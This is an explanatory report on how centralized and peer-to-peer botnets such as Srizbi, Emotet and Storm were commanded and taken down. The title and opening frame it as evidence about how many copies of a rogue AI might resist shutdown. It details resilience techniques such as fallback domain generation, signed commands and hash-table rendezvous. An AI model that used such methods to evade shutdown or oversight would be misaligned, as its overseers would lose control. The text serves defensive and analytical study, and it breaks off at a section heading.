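# Centralized and peer-to-peer botnets: how they were commanded, how they were taken down, and what this suggests about many copies of a rogue AI

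## How botnets take orders and how they are taken down

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, called bots, controlled by a person or group known as the operator, or botmaster. The operator sends orders to the bots and receives stolen data and status reports from them through the command channel. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland define a botnet as a set of compromised machines under one attacker's unified control. The definition doesn't depend on how the attacker broke in. Attackers have used e-mail attachments, guessed passwords and flaws in Windows.

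Operators use botnets to send spam, to steal passwords and bank details, and to flood websites with traffic until they stop responding (a distributed denial-of-service attack). Larger botnets do all of this more effectively. *The Zombie Roundup* (Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, 2005) estimated that a few hundred home computers, each sending one megabit per second, could fill a 155-megabit link of the kind large businesses used at the time. But the operator then has to control thousands of machines, which their owners switch on and off as they please, while police and security companies try to cut the connection. A rogue AI with many scattered copies would face a similar problem, and botnets provide two decades of evidence about it.

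The word "bot" comes from "robot", and the first bots were harmless. They managed channels on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a group-chat system from the late 1980s. One of the earliest, Eggdrop, dates from 1993. Attackers later built bots that joined a chat channel from other people's computers and followed orders the operator typed there. By the mid-2000s such malware was common, at least in the one place Cooke and colleagues looked. They put unpatched Windows machines on the internet twelve times, usually for 12 to 72 hours. Only two of the twelve runs picked up a worm (malware that spreads without a command channel). The machine often ended up in several botnets at once.

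### What the operator wants from the channel

An operator could do without a channel by writing the target and date of an attack into the malware before releasing it. Holz (2009) argues in *Tracking and Mitigation of Malicious Remote Control Networks* that the operator would then have to plan everything well ahead, and that anyone who captured a copy could work out when and where the attack would come. With a live channel, the operator can keep the target secret until the last moment and send out a new version of the malware once antivirus programs begin to recognise the old one.

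The operator wants a channel that reaches every bot quickly. A chat server pushes each order to all connected bots at once, while bots that use a web server poll it at intervals, so an order waits until the next poll. The operator also wants reports back, to count the bots still alive and to collect what they have stolen. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) gives this overview of the whole botnet as the advantage of a central server. Finally, the operator wants the bots to obey nobody else, since a rival or a police force could otherwise take over the botnet. In the chat-based botnets that Holz studied, the operator had to log in with a name and password, usually from one predefined internet domain, before issuing commands.

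### Three layouts, with ten bots

Suppose an operator has a centralized botnet of ten bots, which all fetch their orders from one server. If a defender cleans one bot, the operator still has nine, but if the defender removes the server, the operator can't send orders to any of the ten, even though they are all still infected. *Botnet Communication Topologies* (Ollmann, 2009), a white paper from the security company Damballa, lists speed as the strength of this layout and the single point of failure as its weakness. An operator can run several servers in different countries, which gives a defender more machines to remove, but the targets are still command servers.

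An operator can also place relays between the server and most of the bots. With ten bots, the server might contact only bots 1 and 2, which pass its orders to bots 3 to 6 and bots 7 to 10 respectively. Removing bot 1 then cuts off four other bots until they find a new relay. Removing the server still cuts off all ten, but the relays make it harder to find, because a defender who analyzes bot 5 finds only the address of bot 1. Ollmann notes that each layer delays the orders, and that the operator can split off a branch and rent it to somebody else. *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) describes Waledac, a spam botnet first seen in 2008, which had central servers at the top, relays in the middle and workers at the bottom that sent the spam.

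In a peer-to-peer design, the bots pass orders, updates or contact details to one another. If the ten bots form a circle, each can hold a peer list, a short list of other bots to contact, that names the two nearest bots on either side. An order given to bot 1 then reaches bots 2, 3, 9 and 10 in the first exchange, bots 4, 5, 7 and 8 in the second, and bot 6 in the third. Removing any one bot doesn't break this network, because the order goes around the gap. Splitting the remaining bots into two groups with no link between them takes four well-chosen removals, such as bots 2, 3, 7 and 8. Real networks are larger and less regular, but *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware control techniques, describes the same two properties. It says the operator can give an order to any one machine and let it flood through the rest, and it concludes that a takedown must hit a much larger share of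 the machines than in a centralized botnet. The disadvantage for the operator is that nothing guarantees when an order will arrive, or that it will arrive at all.

Cooke and colleagues ranked the layouts by the largest number of other machines that one captured machine can expose. Capturing the central server exposes all ten bots, while capturing a bot in the circle exposes four. At the low end of the ranking, they imagined a network in which no bot ever holds the address of more than one other and orders spread by random search. Such a network would be very hard to take down but extremely slow.

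In the circle, every bot can contact every other, which in one respect makes the peer-to-peer design look better than it is. Many computers are behind a firewall that blocks connections nobody inside requested, or share one public address with other machines in the same home or office, so outsiders cannot start a connection to them. A bot on such a computer is a non-routable peer, which can start connections but not receive them. A routable peer can do both. *SoK*, by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, includes this difference in its formal graph model of peer-to-peer botnets. If seven of the ten bots were non-routable, every exchange would have to involve one of the other three, and the circle would start to resemble the layout with relays.

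### How bots find their orders

Most bots have used a domain name to find their operator's server. A domain name is a label, such as example.org, that the internet's naming system translates into a numerical address. For each ending, such as .org, a registry keeps the master list of names, and companies called registrars sell entries in it. An operator who builds a name into the malware can move the server to a new address and point the name there. But defenders can ask the registry or registrar to withdraw the name, or a court can order it to.

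Operators responded with the domain generation algorithm, a rule that bots use to compute new domain names, often from the date. According to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara (2013), the operator can run the same rule and needs to register only one of the names, while defenders have to register or block them all. Defenders can also use the rule to take over a botnet. In January 2009, researchers at the same university reverse-engineered the password-stealing botnet Torpig, registered names that the bots were about to try, and held the botnet for roughly ten days. Dittrich reports that the operators then noticed, changed the software and regained control.

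A distributed hash table lets an operator reach bots without a domain name. It is an index spread over many computers that stores each item under a numerical key and lets any participant find the computers holding that key. If the operator and the bots can work out the same key, the operator can leave an order under it for the bots to find. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) compares such keys to mailboxes agreed on by the two sides.

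A bot may have more than one of these routes, including a fallback channel that it tries when the main channel stops responding. A takedown that overlooks the fallback will probably not last. Even so, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 active botnets through domain names alone. This was a forecast from their analysis software, not a result of actual takedowns. They thought operators still relied on domain names because botnets that use them are much easier to build and manage than peer-to-peer ones.

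### Who may give the orders

The layouts describe how an order travels, not who may issue it. Command authority is the power to issue orders that bots will act on. In most peer-to-peer botnets, one operator has kept all of it, although people often assume that a network without a central server has no one in charge.

Signed commands make this possible. The operator uses a secret key to sign each order, and every bot carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. A bot can therefore verify whether an order came from the operator, even if it passed through any number of strangers' computers, including a defender's. Such a botnet has unity of command, meaning that all its units act on the orders of a single authority, but it does not depend on any single machine.

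A botnet can be centralized or peer-to-peer, and its orders can be signed or unsigned. What a defender can do depends on both. If a central server issues unsigned orders, whoever seizes the server can command the bots. If the orders are signed, seizing the server only stops them from being sent. In a peer-to-peer botnet with unsigned orders, any participant can publish orders, and Holz and colleagues recognised that defenders could use this. If the orders are signed, defenders can interfere with delivery but cannot tell the bots to stop. Nugache, a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2006, already signed its commands, and by November 2012 so did all four active peer-to-peer families that Rossow and colleagues examined.

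The same researchers found that bots can use signatures to check orders but not to check one another. Checking one another securely would require a central trusted authority, which does not fit a network that organises itself. A defender can therefore join as a peer and hand out false contact details.

Several of the botnets in that study received orders through a peer-to-peer network but sent stolen data to central servers. Removing those servers usually achieved little, because the operator could use the peer-to-peer network to direct the bots to new ones.

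### The older routine: capture, infiltrate, remove

In 2008, Holz and colleagues described a three-step routine that defenders had developed against centralized botnets. First, defenders capture a sample of the malware, typically with a honeypot, a computer they leave exposed so that attackers will infect it, and run the sample under observation to learn which server it contacts and how it logs in. Second, they infiltrate the command channel with a program that poses as a bot and monitor the orders. Third, they have the server taken offline or its domain name withdrawn.

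This approach is efficient because many bots depend on a few servers. Holz analysed 2,034 samples of self-spreading malware caught by honeypots on a university network and traced them to just 41 command servers. One address accounted for 149 of the samples. The botnets these servers controlled ranged from a few hundred bots to almost 10,000, so a complaint to one company could cut thousands of machines off from their commands, although some companies did not cooperate.

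The last step does not work against a peer-to-peer botnet, which has no central server whose removal would shut it down. Defenders can still capture a sample and infiltrate the network. Infiltration is in some ways easier than with a centralized botnet, because a bot must carry the addresses of its first peers.

### What each tool leaves untouched

Seizing or disconnecting command servers stops orders at once but leaves every bot infected. If the operator has spare servers, the effect is brief. In August 2010 the startup Last Line of Defense approached the hosting companies that controlled two-thirds of the command servers behind Pushdo, a spam botnet of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million machines. Spam fell for about 48 hours, and then the backup servers took over. Dittrich notes that the company had expected this.

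Taking a botnet's domains works even when its servers are in countries that ignore complaints, but it leaves those servers running, along with any command route that does not use the domain names. In February 2010, Microsoft obtained a court order that put 277 Waledac domains out of service, but defenders also had to corrupt the peer lists in the relay tier before the operator lost control. The method also depends on an honest registrar. According to Nadji and colleagues, the operators of Mariposa, a botnet that defenders attacked in 2009, got their domains back by bribing a registrar.

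A sinkhole is a machine to which defenders redirect bots so that the bots no longer reach their operator. Defenders can do this by pointing a seized domain name at the machine. The computers stay infected, and somebody has to keep the sinkhole running, possibly for years. However, the sinkhole logs which computers contact it and when. Rossow and colleagues prefer it for that reason to breaking a network into pieces, which leaves defenders with no list of victims and usually no way back into the network.

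Peer-list poisoning replaces the entries in bots' peer lists with dead addresses or sinkholes. The ten bots in the circle hold forty entries between them. If a defender changed all forty to the address of one sinkhole, the network would become centralized, with the defender at the hub. In March 2012 researchers poisoned the peer lists of Kelihos, another spam botnet. Tillmann Werner of the security company CrowdStrike told Dark Reading's *Deja Vu* that his team posed as a peer and, when bots requested a peer list, supplied one that led back to its own machines. The operators released a new version of their software, but this did not save the network. Poisoning leaves the operator's signing key and any fallback channel intact, and a bot with an emptied list may recover if other bots still have its address and contact it.

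Cleaning infected machines is the only measure that removes the bots themselves, and it is the hardest to carry out at scale. The owners live all over the world, and Holz thought that contacting them one by one was close to infeasible. Cleaning their machines remotely without permission raises legal problems. When a US court let the authorities take over the Coreflood botnet in April 2011, it allowed them to send the bots a "stop" command, but they could send a "remove" command only if the computer's owner had agreed in writing. In October 2010, Dutch police used the captured servers of the Bredolab botnet to display a warning on infected computers, with a link to cleaning instructions. As many as 100,000 people followed the link. The police estimated 30 million infections, but that was a running total, not the number of machines infected at the time. Cleaning also leaves the operator free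 to infect the same computers again.

Arresting a botnet's operator does not shut the botnet down. Its servers keep running, and anyone else with the password or key can still command its bots. Arrests can also depend on luck. Spanish police caught a leader of the Mariposa group because he once connected to a command server without the service that hid his address. An arrest also does not stop others from using software already in circulation. German police arrested Agobot's author in May 2004, a month after its source code had appeared on various websites, and other people kept producing variants.

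Each tool leaves part of a botnet intact, so it makes sense to combine them, and Dittrich offers some evidence that this works. He compared nine well-publicised takedowns from 2009 to 2011. Four of the five that used legal process succeeded at the first attempt (Waledac, Rustock, Coreflood and Kelihos), and all four combined court orders with technical measures. The fifth, Bredolab, did not, although Dutch police seized its servers under criminal procedure. None of the four takedowns that relied on technical measures alone succeeded at the first attempt. Nine cases chosen for their publicity cannot prove much, and success meant only that the operator lost that network. Kelihos appeared ten months after the Waledac takedown and resembled Waledac so closely that researchers believed it was a rewrite.

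## Botnets run from central servers: Srizbi in 2008 and Emotet in 2021

Srizbi was a spam botnet that appeared in mid-2007. Emotet, first seen in 2014, broke into computers so that other criminals could install their malware on them. Both took orders from central servers. In November 2008 two network companies cut off Srizbi's servers, but two weeks later its operators had regained control of some of their bots. In January 2021 police captured Emotet's servers and used them to delete the malware from infected computers. Emotet's operators needed almost ten months to return and had to start with new bots.

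### How Srizbi's servers handed out work

Srizbi sent the spam for Reactor Mailer, a service that a firm called Elphisoft rented to customers. Stern (2009) describes how the system handled a mailing in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*. A customer set up a task, and the server split it into small work units, each with message templates, data files and lists of addresses. A bot requested a unit, composed and sent the messages, and reported back when it finished. The server totaled these reports to show the customer the mailing's progress.

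In earlier versions, the data centre generated every message and used infected computers only as relays, so its network connection limited how much spam it could send. Letting the bots compose the messages removed that limit, while the server still decided what each bot would send and to whom. Stern, who worked for the mail-security company IronPort, estimated that Srizbi at its peak sent up to 80 billion messages a day, or 60% of the world's spam.

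The size of the botnet is less certain. Srizbi carried its own network software, which opened connections in an unusual way, so researchers could recognise its bots from their traffic. Stern counted the bots that mailed one set of spam traps and found an average of 140,000 a day in 2008, with a peak of nearly 260,000. These figures are lower bounds because some bots never mailed the traps.

Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, estimated how many bots such a count misses. They recorded the Srizbi bots that contacted mail servers at the University of Wisconsin and at a company in Tokyo, multiplied the two counts, and divided by the number of bots seen at both. If each site saw 100 bots and 50 of them were the same, the estimate would be 200. For April 2008 this gave 210,000 to 275,000 bots a day. The formula assumes that bots seen at one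 site were no more likely than other bots to be seen at the other. If the busiest bots tended to mail both, the true number was higher.

### Every server in one building

Stern found at least 25 Elphisoft servers, each with its own pool of bots and presumably its own customers. All of them were in one data centre in San Jose, California, on the network of McColo, a hosting company that kept its customers online regardless of complaints. Stern called this a critical error. Extra servers protect an operator against the loss of one machine, but these all depended on McColo's connection to the internet.

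McColo bought that connection from two larger companies, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that both decided to withdraw their service after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. They disconnected McColo on 11 November 2008, and six major botnets lost their command servers at once.

The disconnection was fast because it needed neither a court order nor a police raid, but it left no defender in control of the servers. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources, had warned about McColo for several years. In *Another one bytes the dust*, it assumed that the shutdown had also set back any police investigation of the criminals whose servers were there.

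### How far spam fell, and for how long

Spam fell immediately, though estimates of the drop varied. IronPort's worldwide estimate fell 58%, from 153 billion messages a day to 64.1 billion, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008). Google filtered e-mail for businesses, and its review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), reported a 70% drop. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%.

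Other reports of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from mail systems that refuse connections from known bots before they start counting. These systems had never counted most of the botnets' spam, so their counts changed little when it stopped. Clayton found a related effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of them, the provider rejected mail sent to addresses that did not exist. This check caught up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

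The recovery was uneven too. After four weeks, IronPort's estimate had risen back to 94.6 billion messages a day, 62% of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March 2009, four months after the shutdown. In Mori and colleagues' records, spam at a small research network had almost recovered by April, while the company in Tokyo was still receiving less than before in early May.

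Much of the returning spam came from other botnets. Joe Stewart, a botnet researcher at the security company SecureWorks, told Computerworld that some spammers had moved to Cutwail, which the shutdown had barely affected, and others to Mega-D, which had lost its servers at McColo but had set up new ones. Xarvester, previously a minor botnet, had grown to at least 130,000 bots. The volume of spam therefore shows how the spam trade recovered, but it is weak evidence of whether Srizbi's operators got their bots back.

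### The contest over Srizbi's fallback names

When Srizbi's bots could not reach McColo, they fell back on computing new domain names and trying those, a technique that the Conficker botnet soon used on a larger scale. The security company FireEye analyzed a copy of Srizbi, worked out how it generated the names, and began to register them before the operators could. The bots moved to a new set of names every three days, and FireEye registered a couple of hundred in all (Keizer, 2008, *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*).

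Registering the names kept the operators out and also gave FireEye the internet address of every bot that tried to connect, as the company's Julia Wolf explained in a 2009 talk, *The Day Spam Stopped (The Srizbi Botnet Takedown)*. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reports that FireEye had by then seen more than 450,000 bots trying and failing to find their servers.

FireEye's chief security content officer, Fengmin Gong, told Keizer that the company stopped buying domain names because it could not afford to continue. It had to hold the names in every cycle, because the operators needed only one cycle in which the names were available. Gong had seen the purchases as a way to gain time to clean the infected computers. FireEye was still discussing with Microsoft and two domain-name companies, VeriSign and Network Solutions, how to reach the computers' more than 100,000 owners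 and who might pay for such registrations in future.

The operators then registered the five names for the next cycle and pointed them to servers in Estonia. Bots began to connect late on 25 November, two weeks after the shutdown. The servers first sent them a new version of the malware with the Estonian addresses built in. They then sent an order to send spam, starting with a mailing aimed at Russian speakers.

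iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns* quotes FireEye's prediction that people would ask how the operators could update the botnet when a security firm had "near complete control over it". FireEye had used that control to block the operators and count the bots, but it had not removed the malware, so whoever held the next set of domain names could still command every bot.

The new servers did not last long either. Alex Lanstein of FireEye told The Register (2008) that some 100,000 bots had been able to connect to them for about 13 hours, although many of those computers were probably switched off. Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* reported that the Estonian host, a very small company named Starline Web Services, then cut the servers off. However, one server in Frankfurt kept running.

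Rustock, another spam botnet with servers at McColo, had no such fallback. Most of its bots had McColo's numerical addresses built in, and Stewart at first thought that its operators might never recover the bots. But on 15 November a reseller reconnected McColo to the internet through the Swedish company Telia. Telia ended the connection within hours, after complaints. According to Keizer, Rustock's operators used those hours to direct some of the bots to a server in Russia. A central server can redirect every bot that contacts it, so even a brief reconnection can undo part of a takedown.

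### How much of Srizbi came back

Researchers disagreed about how far Srizbi recovered. Stern wrote that by early February 2009 it was again sending 60% of all spam. In December 2008, Stewart called reports of its revival "mostly untrue" and said he saw bots trying unregistered domain names. In a later review on the website of Sophos, a security company, he wrote that Srizbi had still not recovered months after the shutdown.

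The traffic records of Mori and colleagues suggest that Srizbi only partly recovered. The older of its two versions disappeared on the day of the shutdown and never returned. The newer version, active since late October, came back after two weeks but on fewer computers than the older one had infected. At the company in Tokyo, Srizbi accounted for 30% to 45% of spam between April and July 2008, and for 6% to 8% of a smaller total in January and February 2009. Srizbi's share varied widely between mail systems, so Stern's figure may be right for the spam traps he used. But it is hard to reconcile with the other evidence if it is taken to describe the whole botnet.

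Stewart said this was because Srizbi was "in the hands of a lot of people", some of whom had regained their bots while others had not. This fits Stern's finding that each server had a separate pool of bots. So Srizbi was centralized but did not have a fully unified command. Its operators shared the software and the hosting company but divided control of the bots.

Delay also hurt the operators. A botnet constantly loses machines as owners clean or replace their computers, and Srizbi's operators could not infect new ones through servers that were offline. Stewart thought they had to decide whether to recover the remaining bots or build a new botnet.

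In February 2009, Microsoft added Srizbi to the malware removal tool that it updates each month. Stern found that this cleaned nearly all the infected computers within weeks, and he saw no attempt by the operators to recover the rest. He was writing only six weeks later and thought it too early to judge the long-term effect. He also reported that spam had dropped to its mid-2007 level. In the same month Google, which saw different mail from Stern's company, found spam back at its level before the McColo shutdown. Cleaning seems to have ended Srizbi, but Google's figures suggest that Srizbi's customers easily found other botnets.

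### Emotet's servers and customers

Emotet started as malware for stealing bank details. By 2021, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), its operators were selling access to infected computers. They sent e-mails with malicious Word documents, often disguised as invoices or shipping notices. If the recipient opened the document and allowed its hidden code to run, Emotet installed itself and could then install whatever a paying customer supplied. TrickBot, a botnet built on banking malware, and the ransomware Ryuk both spread this way.

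A single Emotet infection could do a lot of damage. In 2017, Emotet infected a North Carolina school district's network. The network was down for about two weeks, and the district lost more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

Emotet's operators used several hundred servers around the world, avoiding Elphisoft's mistake of putting everything in one place. The servers had different jobs, such as managing the bots, infecting new computers and serving other criminal groups. Each bot carried a list of outer command servers, which passed its traffic inward to a few main ones. Dutch police found two of the three main servers in the Netherlands. The operators kept the malware on separate distribution servers, typically websites they had hacked.

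No single company could disconnect such a network. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers about compromised addresses on their systems and told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others. But the tiers still led to a small number of machines, and anyone who controlled those machines could reach the bots through the operators' own servers.

### The police send an update

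On 27 January 2021 Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, announced that authorities had taken control of Emotet's servers. The operation involved the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The investigators took the network down from the inside and redirected the infected computers to servers run by the police.

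Investigators used records on the captured servers to identify about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. This total covers nine and a half months, so fewer bots would have been active on any one day. The authorities passed information about victims to national computer emergency teams, which could warn the owners.

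The police then used Emotet's own update system, through which bots regularly downloaded new versions of the malware from the servers. Police outside the United States, working with the FBI, replaced the malware on servers in their countries with their own file, and the bots downloaded it at their next scheduled update. The file stopped the operators from communicating with the infected computers, so they could not install anything more on them.

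The file, which Germany's federal police (the BKA) had produced, also contained an uninstaller. On 25 April 2021, three months after the seizure, the uninstaller deleted Emotet from the computers that had received the file. It ran without requiring the owners' written consent, unlike the "remove" command in the Coreflood case.

The police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, so a computer could be free of Emotet and still have a password stealer or ransomware on it. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had put on the computers, not the owners' own information.

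### How Emotet came back

Some experts doubted from the start that Emotet was finished. Ukrainian police had raided an apartment as part of the operation, but John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas that arresting the main people and keeping them in custody matters even more for a lasting takedown. There was a precedent in TrickBot, a botnet that had survived attempts by Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command to disrupt it.

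Emotet returned through TrickBot. On 14 November 2021 the German security company G Data noticed that computers infected with TrickBot were downloading a new version of Emotet. Emotet, which had once installed TrickBot for a fee, got its first new machines this way. Its operators could not regain control of their old bots because the police had cut the connection to them and then deleted the malware.

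The rebuilt botnet was much smaller at first. By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries since the botnet's return. The earlier figure of 1.6 million covers a different period and comes from a different method, but the gap is too wide for method alone to explain. The operators had lost their servers and almost all their bots in the takedown, but they still had their software and their contacts in the criminal market, which were enough to start again.

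### Why a captured server can command the bots

Central command let the operators of both botnets send orders quickly and receive full reports. It also let them replace the malware on all the bots through a single channel, as Srizbi's operators did from Estonia within hours of regaining contact.

A defender who captures the channel gets these advantages too. The police got a list of victims from the records Emotet's operators used to manage their bots. They also put a file that removed the malware on the captured servers, and Emotet's update system delivered it to the bots. The bots ran the file, so any signature checks they made did not protect the operators.

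Disconnecting a server, unlike seizing it, leaves nobody in control of the bots. After the McColo shutdown, Srizbi's bots kept trying new domain names, and what happened to them depended on who registered those names first. The Emotet operation took longer to prepare and needed the cooperation of police in many countries, but it let the police reach the bots themselves, which the companies that disconnected McColo could not do.

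### Central servers in 2026

Criminals still build botnets this way. In June 2026 police and private companies acted against three kinds of malware, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, as part of Operation Endgame, a series of international actions that began in May 2024. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, a statement by Europol, lists Canada, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States as participants, along with Microsoft and other companies. They acted against 326 servers and 142 domains and recovered up to 27 million stolen login credentials.

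SocGholish, in use since 2017, spread through hacked websites that offered visitors a fake browser update. Amadey spread mainly through deceptive e-mails and could install other malware. StealC collected passwords and other data. Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026.

Europol says the authorities disabled the SocGholish botnet by taking over its domain names and taking its servers offline. Dutch police also removed the malware and hidden access points from 14,971 websites that had been spreading SocGholish, and told the owners to change their passwords. This took away a way for the operators to infect new computers, but it did not clean computers on which people had already installed the fake update.

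The server and domain counts measure what the authorities removed, but the operators can replace much of it. Operation Endgame's first phase, in May 2024, was the largest international action against botnets up to that time, yet successor groups emerged afterward. A year later the authorities took down some 300 servers and 650 domains in a second phase aimed partly at those groups. In November 2025 they took down another 1,025 servers, belonging to three other malware operations.

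## Storm: commands found through a file-sharing network, 2007 to 2008

Storm was a spam botnet that got its name in January 2007, when it spread through e-mails with the subject line "230 dead as storm batters Europe". Holz and colleagues searched a year of collected spam and found an earlier Storm message from 29 December 2006, which contained New Year's wishes and had the malware attached. Later e-mails were disguised as greeting cards or linked to websites that attacked the visitor's browser. The operators used the bots to send spam and to flood other computers with traffic.

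Storm's bots looked up their servers in Overnet, a file-sharing network without a central index, whereas Srizbi's bots fell back on computed domain names and Emotet's carried a list of addresses. The program behind Overnet, eDonkey2000, had officially shut down in early 2006, but many people were still using compatible software, so Storm's operators had a working network of strangers' computers from the start. No registrar or hosting company could withdraw an entry from Overnet, but the network accepted entries from anyone, including defenders.

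### How a bot found a server

Overnet kept its index in a distributed hash table. Each participant had a random 128-bit ID, and each entry had a key of the same length. Computers with IDs fairly close to a key stored the entries for that key.

The software measured how close two numbers were by comparing them digit by digit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. In an example from Holz and colleagues, 1011 and 0111 differ in their first two digits, so the distance between them is 1100, or 12 in decimal. By the same rule, 1011 and 1010 differ only in the last digit, so the distance is 1. Numbers that begin with the same digits are therefore close together.

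Each participant knew only some of the others, so it had to search in steps. It asked three peers for contacts closer to the key, asked those contacts the same question, and stopped when it was given no closer contacts. Enright, Voelker and colleagues, in *Storm* (2008), compare this to a line of people, numbered from 1 to 100, who hold numbered envelopes. Somebody looking for envelope 34 might ask person 71, who points to persons 56 and 51, who in turn point to persons 37 and 30. Neither 37 nor 30 knows anyone closer, so those two should have the envelope.

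A Storm bot went through these steps to find its orders:

1. It contacted a few peers from a list that came with the malware, and so joined Overnet.
2. It set its clock from an internet time service and combined the date with a random number from 0 to 31. The result was one of 32 possible keys for that day.
3. It searched Overnet for that key. Machines working for the operators had already published entries under the same keys.
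4. It read the entry, which looked like a listing for a video file but encoded the internet address of a control server.
5. It connected directly to that server and received its work, such as a spam template with a list of addresses.

The 32 daily keys served the same purpose as Srizbi's computed domain names, and a defender who knew the rule for either could work out in advance where the bots would look. Holz and colleagues found the keys by running a bot on an isolated Windows computer, noting the key it searched for, restoring the computer to a clean state and repeating the process until they had all 32. This method didn't rely on the program's code. By setting the computer's clock ahead, they could also get the keys for future days. Publishing under an Overnet key was free, whereas FireEye had to pay for every domain name it took from Srizbi's operators.

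### Central command behind a shared index

By mid-2007, Storm's command was still central, and its peer-to-peer network did not carry the operators' orders, although Storm is often described as a peer-to-peer botnet. According to Enright and colleagues, bots used the network only to advertise and find the machines through which orders came.

The machine that a bot found was often a relay, another infected computer that passed traffic between the bots and the operators' servers. If outsiders could contact a bot directly, it signaled that it could serve as a relay by publishing an entry under one set of 32 daily keys, which only the operators searched. The operators could then make it a relay by sending it an encrypted message. The new relay published entries under a second set of 32 keys, which the ordinary bots searched.

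This arrangement hid the operators' servers behind several layers of other people's computers and let the operators replace any relay that went offline. However, the bots still depended on those servers. If a defender had found and removed the servers, the bots could still have found relays but would have received no work from them. Holz and colleagues left the search for the machines behind the peer-to-peer network to future research.

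According to Sophos' *Storm Worm*, bots in the first version of Storm used the peer-to-peer network to get a web address from which they downloaded further malware. The operators added the relays within a few months. In October 2007 they began to scramble the bots' messages with a fixed key, which separated newly infected computers from Overnet's ordinary users. Holz and colleagues call the resulting private network Stormnet.

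The change stranded older bots on Overnet, where about 5,000 were still active at any one time the following spring, according to Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008). It did little to keep researchers out, because they extracted the fixed key from the malware. Since nobody shared files on Stormnet, researchers also no longer had to separate bots from ordinary users.

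### How large Storm was

In the summer and autumn of 2007, the press published very large estimates of Storm's size and power. Gaudin (2007), in *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers*, wrote that the botnet easily overpowered the world's largest supercomputers. Matt Sergeant of the e-mail security company MessageLabs said that about 2 million of the botnet's computers sent spam on any given day and that he suspected it had up to 50 million in total, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Storm Worm More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (2007). In October, Schneier (2007), in *Gathering "Storm" Superworm Poses Grave Threat to PC Nets*, reported estimates from 1 million to 50 million.

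To count the bots directly, Holz and colleagues wrote a crawler, a program that asked each peer for its contacts, then asked those contacts for theirs, until it found no new peers. Running on one computer, it could cover the whole network in 20 to 40 seconds. Between October 2007 and early February 2008, it found 45,000 to 80,000 peers online in Overnet at a time. These counts were upper limits on the number of bots there, because they included people who were only sharing files.

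To find peers that were certainly infected, the researchers had to see what each one published. They used a Sybil attack, in which one party joins a network under many false identities. They created 2²⁴ identities (nearly 17 million) on a single computer, spread evenly over the range of possible IDs. The computer announced the false identities to the real peers, which added some of them to their contact lists. When a peer's search reached a false identity, the computer replied with other false identities that appeared closer to the key, until the peer sent its request to one of them. The computer could then record what the peer was publishing or looking for.

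The researchers saw 5,000 to 6,000 peers a day publishing Storm's characteristic entries in Overnet. The true number of bots was higher, since only bots with public addresses published such entries, and not all of those did. In Stormnet, every genuine peer was a bot, so the researchers could count bots with the crawler. They ran it every 30 minutes from early December 2007 to early February 2008 and found between 5,000 and 40,000 peers online. The number rose sharply when Storm sent a wave of infectious e-mails over Christmas and the New Year, and settled in January at 15,000 to 30,000.

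The press figures are estimates of all infected computers, including those switched off, whereas a crawler counts only those switched on and connected at one moment. Brandon Enright of the University of California, San Diego, estimated that 1.5 million computers were infected in July 2007, of which about 200,000 were reachable at any given time, as Slashdot's *Storm Worm Being Reduced to a Squall* reports. By October he had lowered his estimates to 160,000 infected and 20,000 reachable, according to iTnews' *Storm Worm may have blown itself out*. The figure of 20,000 fits the range that Holz and colleagues found soon afterwards. Even Enright's July total was 3% of the 50 million that Sergeant suspected.

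Counting over a longer period can also inflate the result. Many home computers change their internet address from time to time, and each new address looks like another bot. Over October 2007, Holz and colleagues saw almost 1.8 million addresses in Overnet but only about 427,000 IDs. Kanich and colleagues calculated that counting every ID seen in Stormnet over a typical day in early 2008 would give more than 900,000 bots, and counting addresses would give more than 300,000. They thought the actual number was probably below 40,000.

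The count of IDs was so high partly because other researchers were on the network. Enright's crawler used a new random ID for every message, so over time it looked like millions of bots to anyone who counted IDs. On 4 April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven other parties on the network, in Germany, Iran, Sweden, France and the United States. The one in Germany was flooding Storm with thousands of false addresses. On another day, an unknown party added about 5,000 nonexistent hosts.

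A programming error in Storm helped Kanich and colleagues identify the real bots. The malware's random number generator could produce only 32,767 IDs, so any peer with another ID was an impostor. The error also meant that bots often shared an ID. Holz and colleagues excluded IDs that appeared at several addresses from their Overnet count, so they may have missed some real bots. This could not account for the higher press estimates, but it makes their figures less exact than the narrow ranges suggest.

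### Surrounding a key and flooding it

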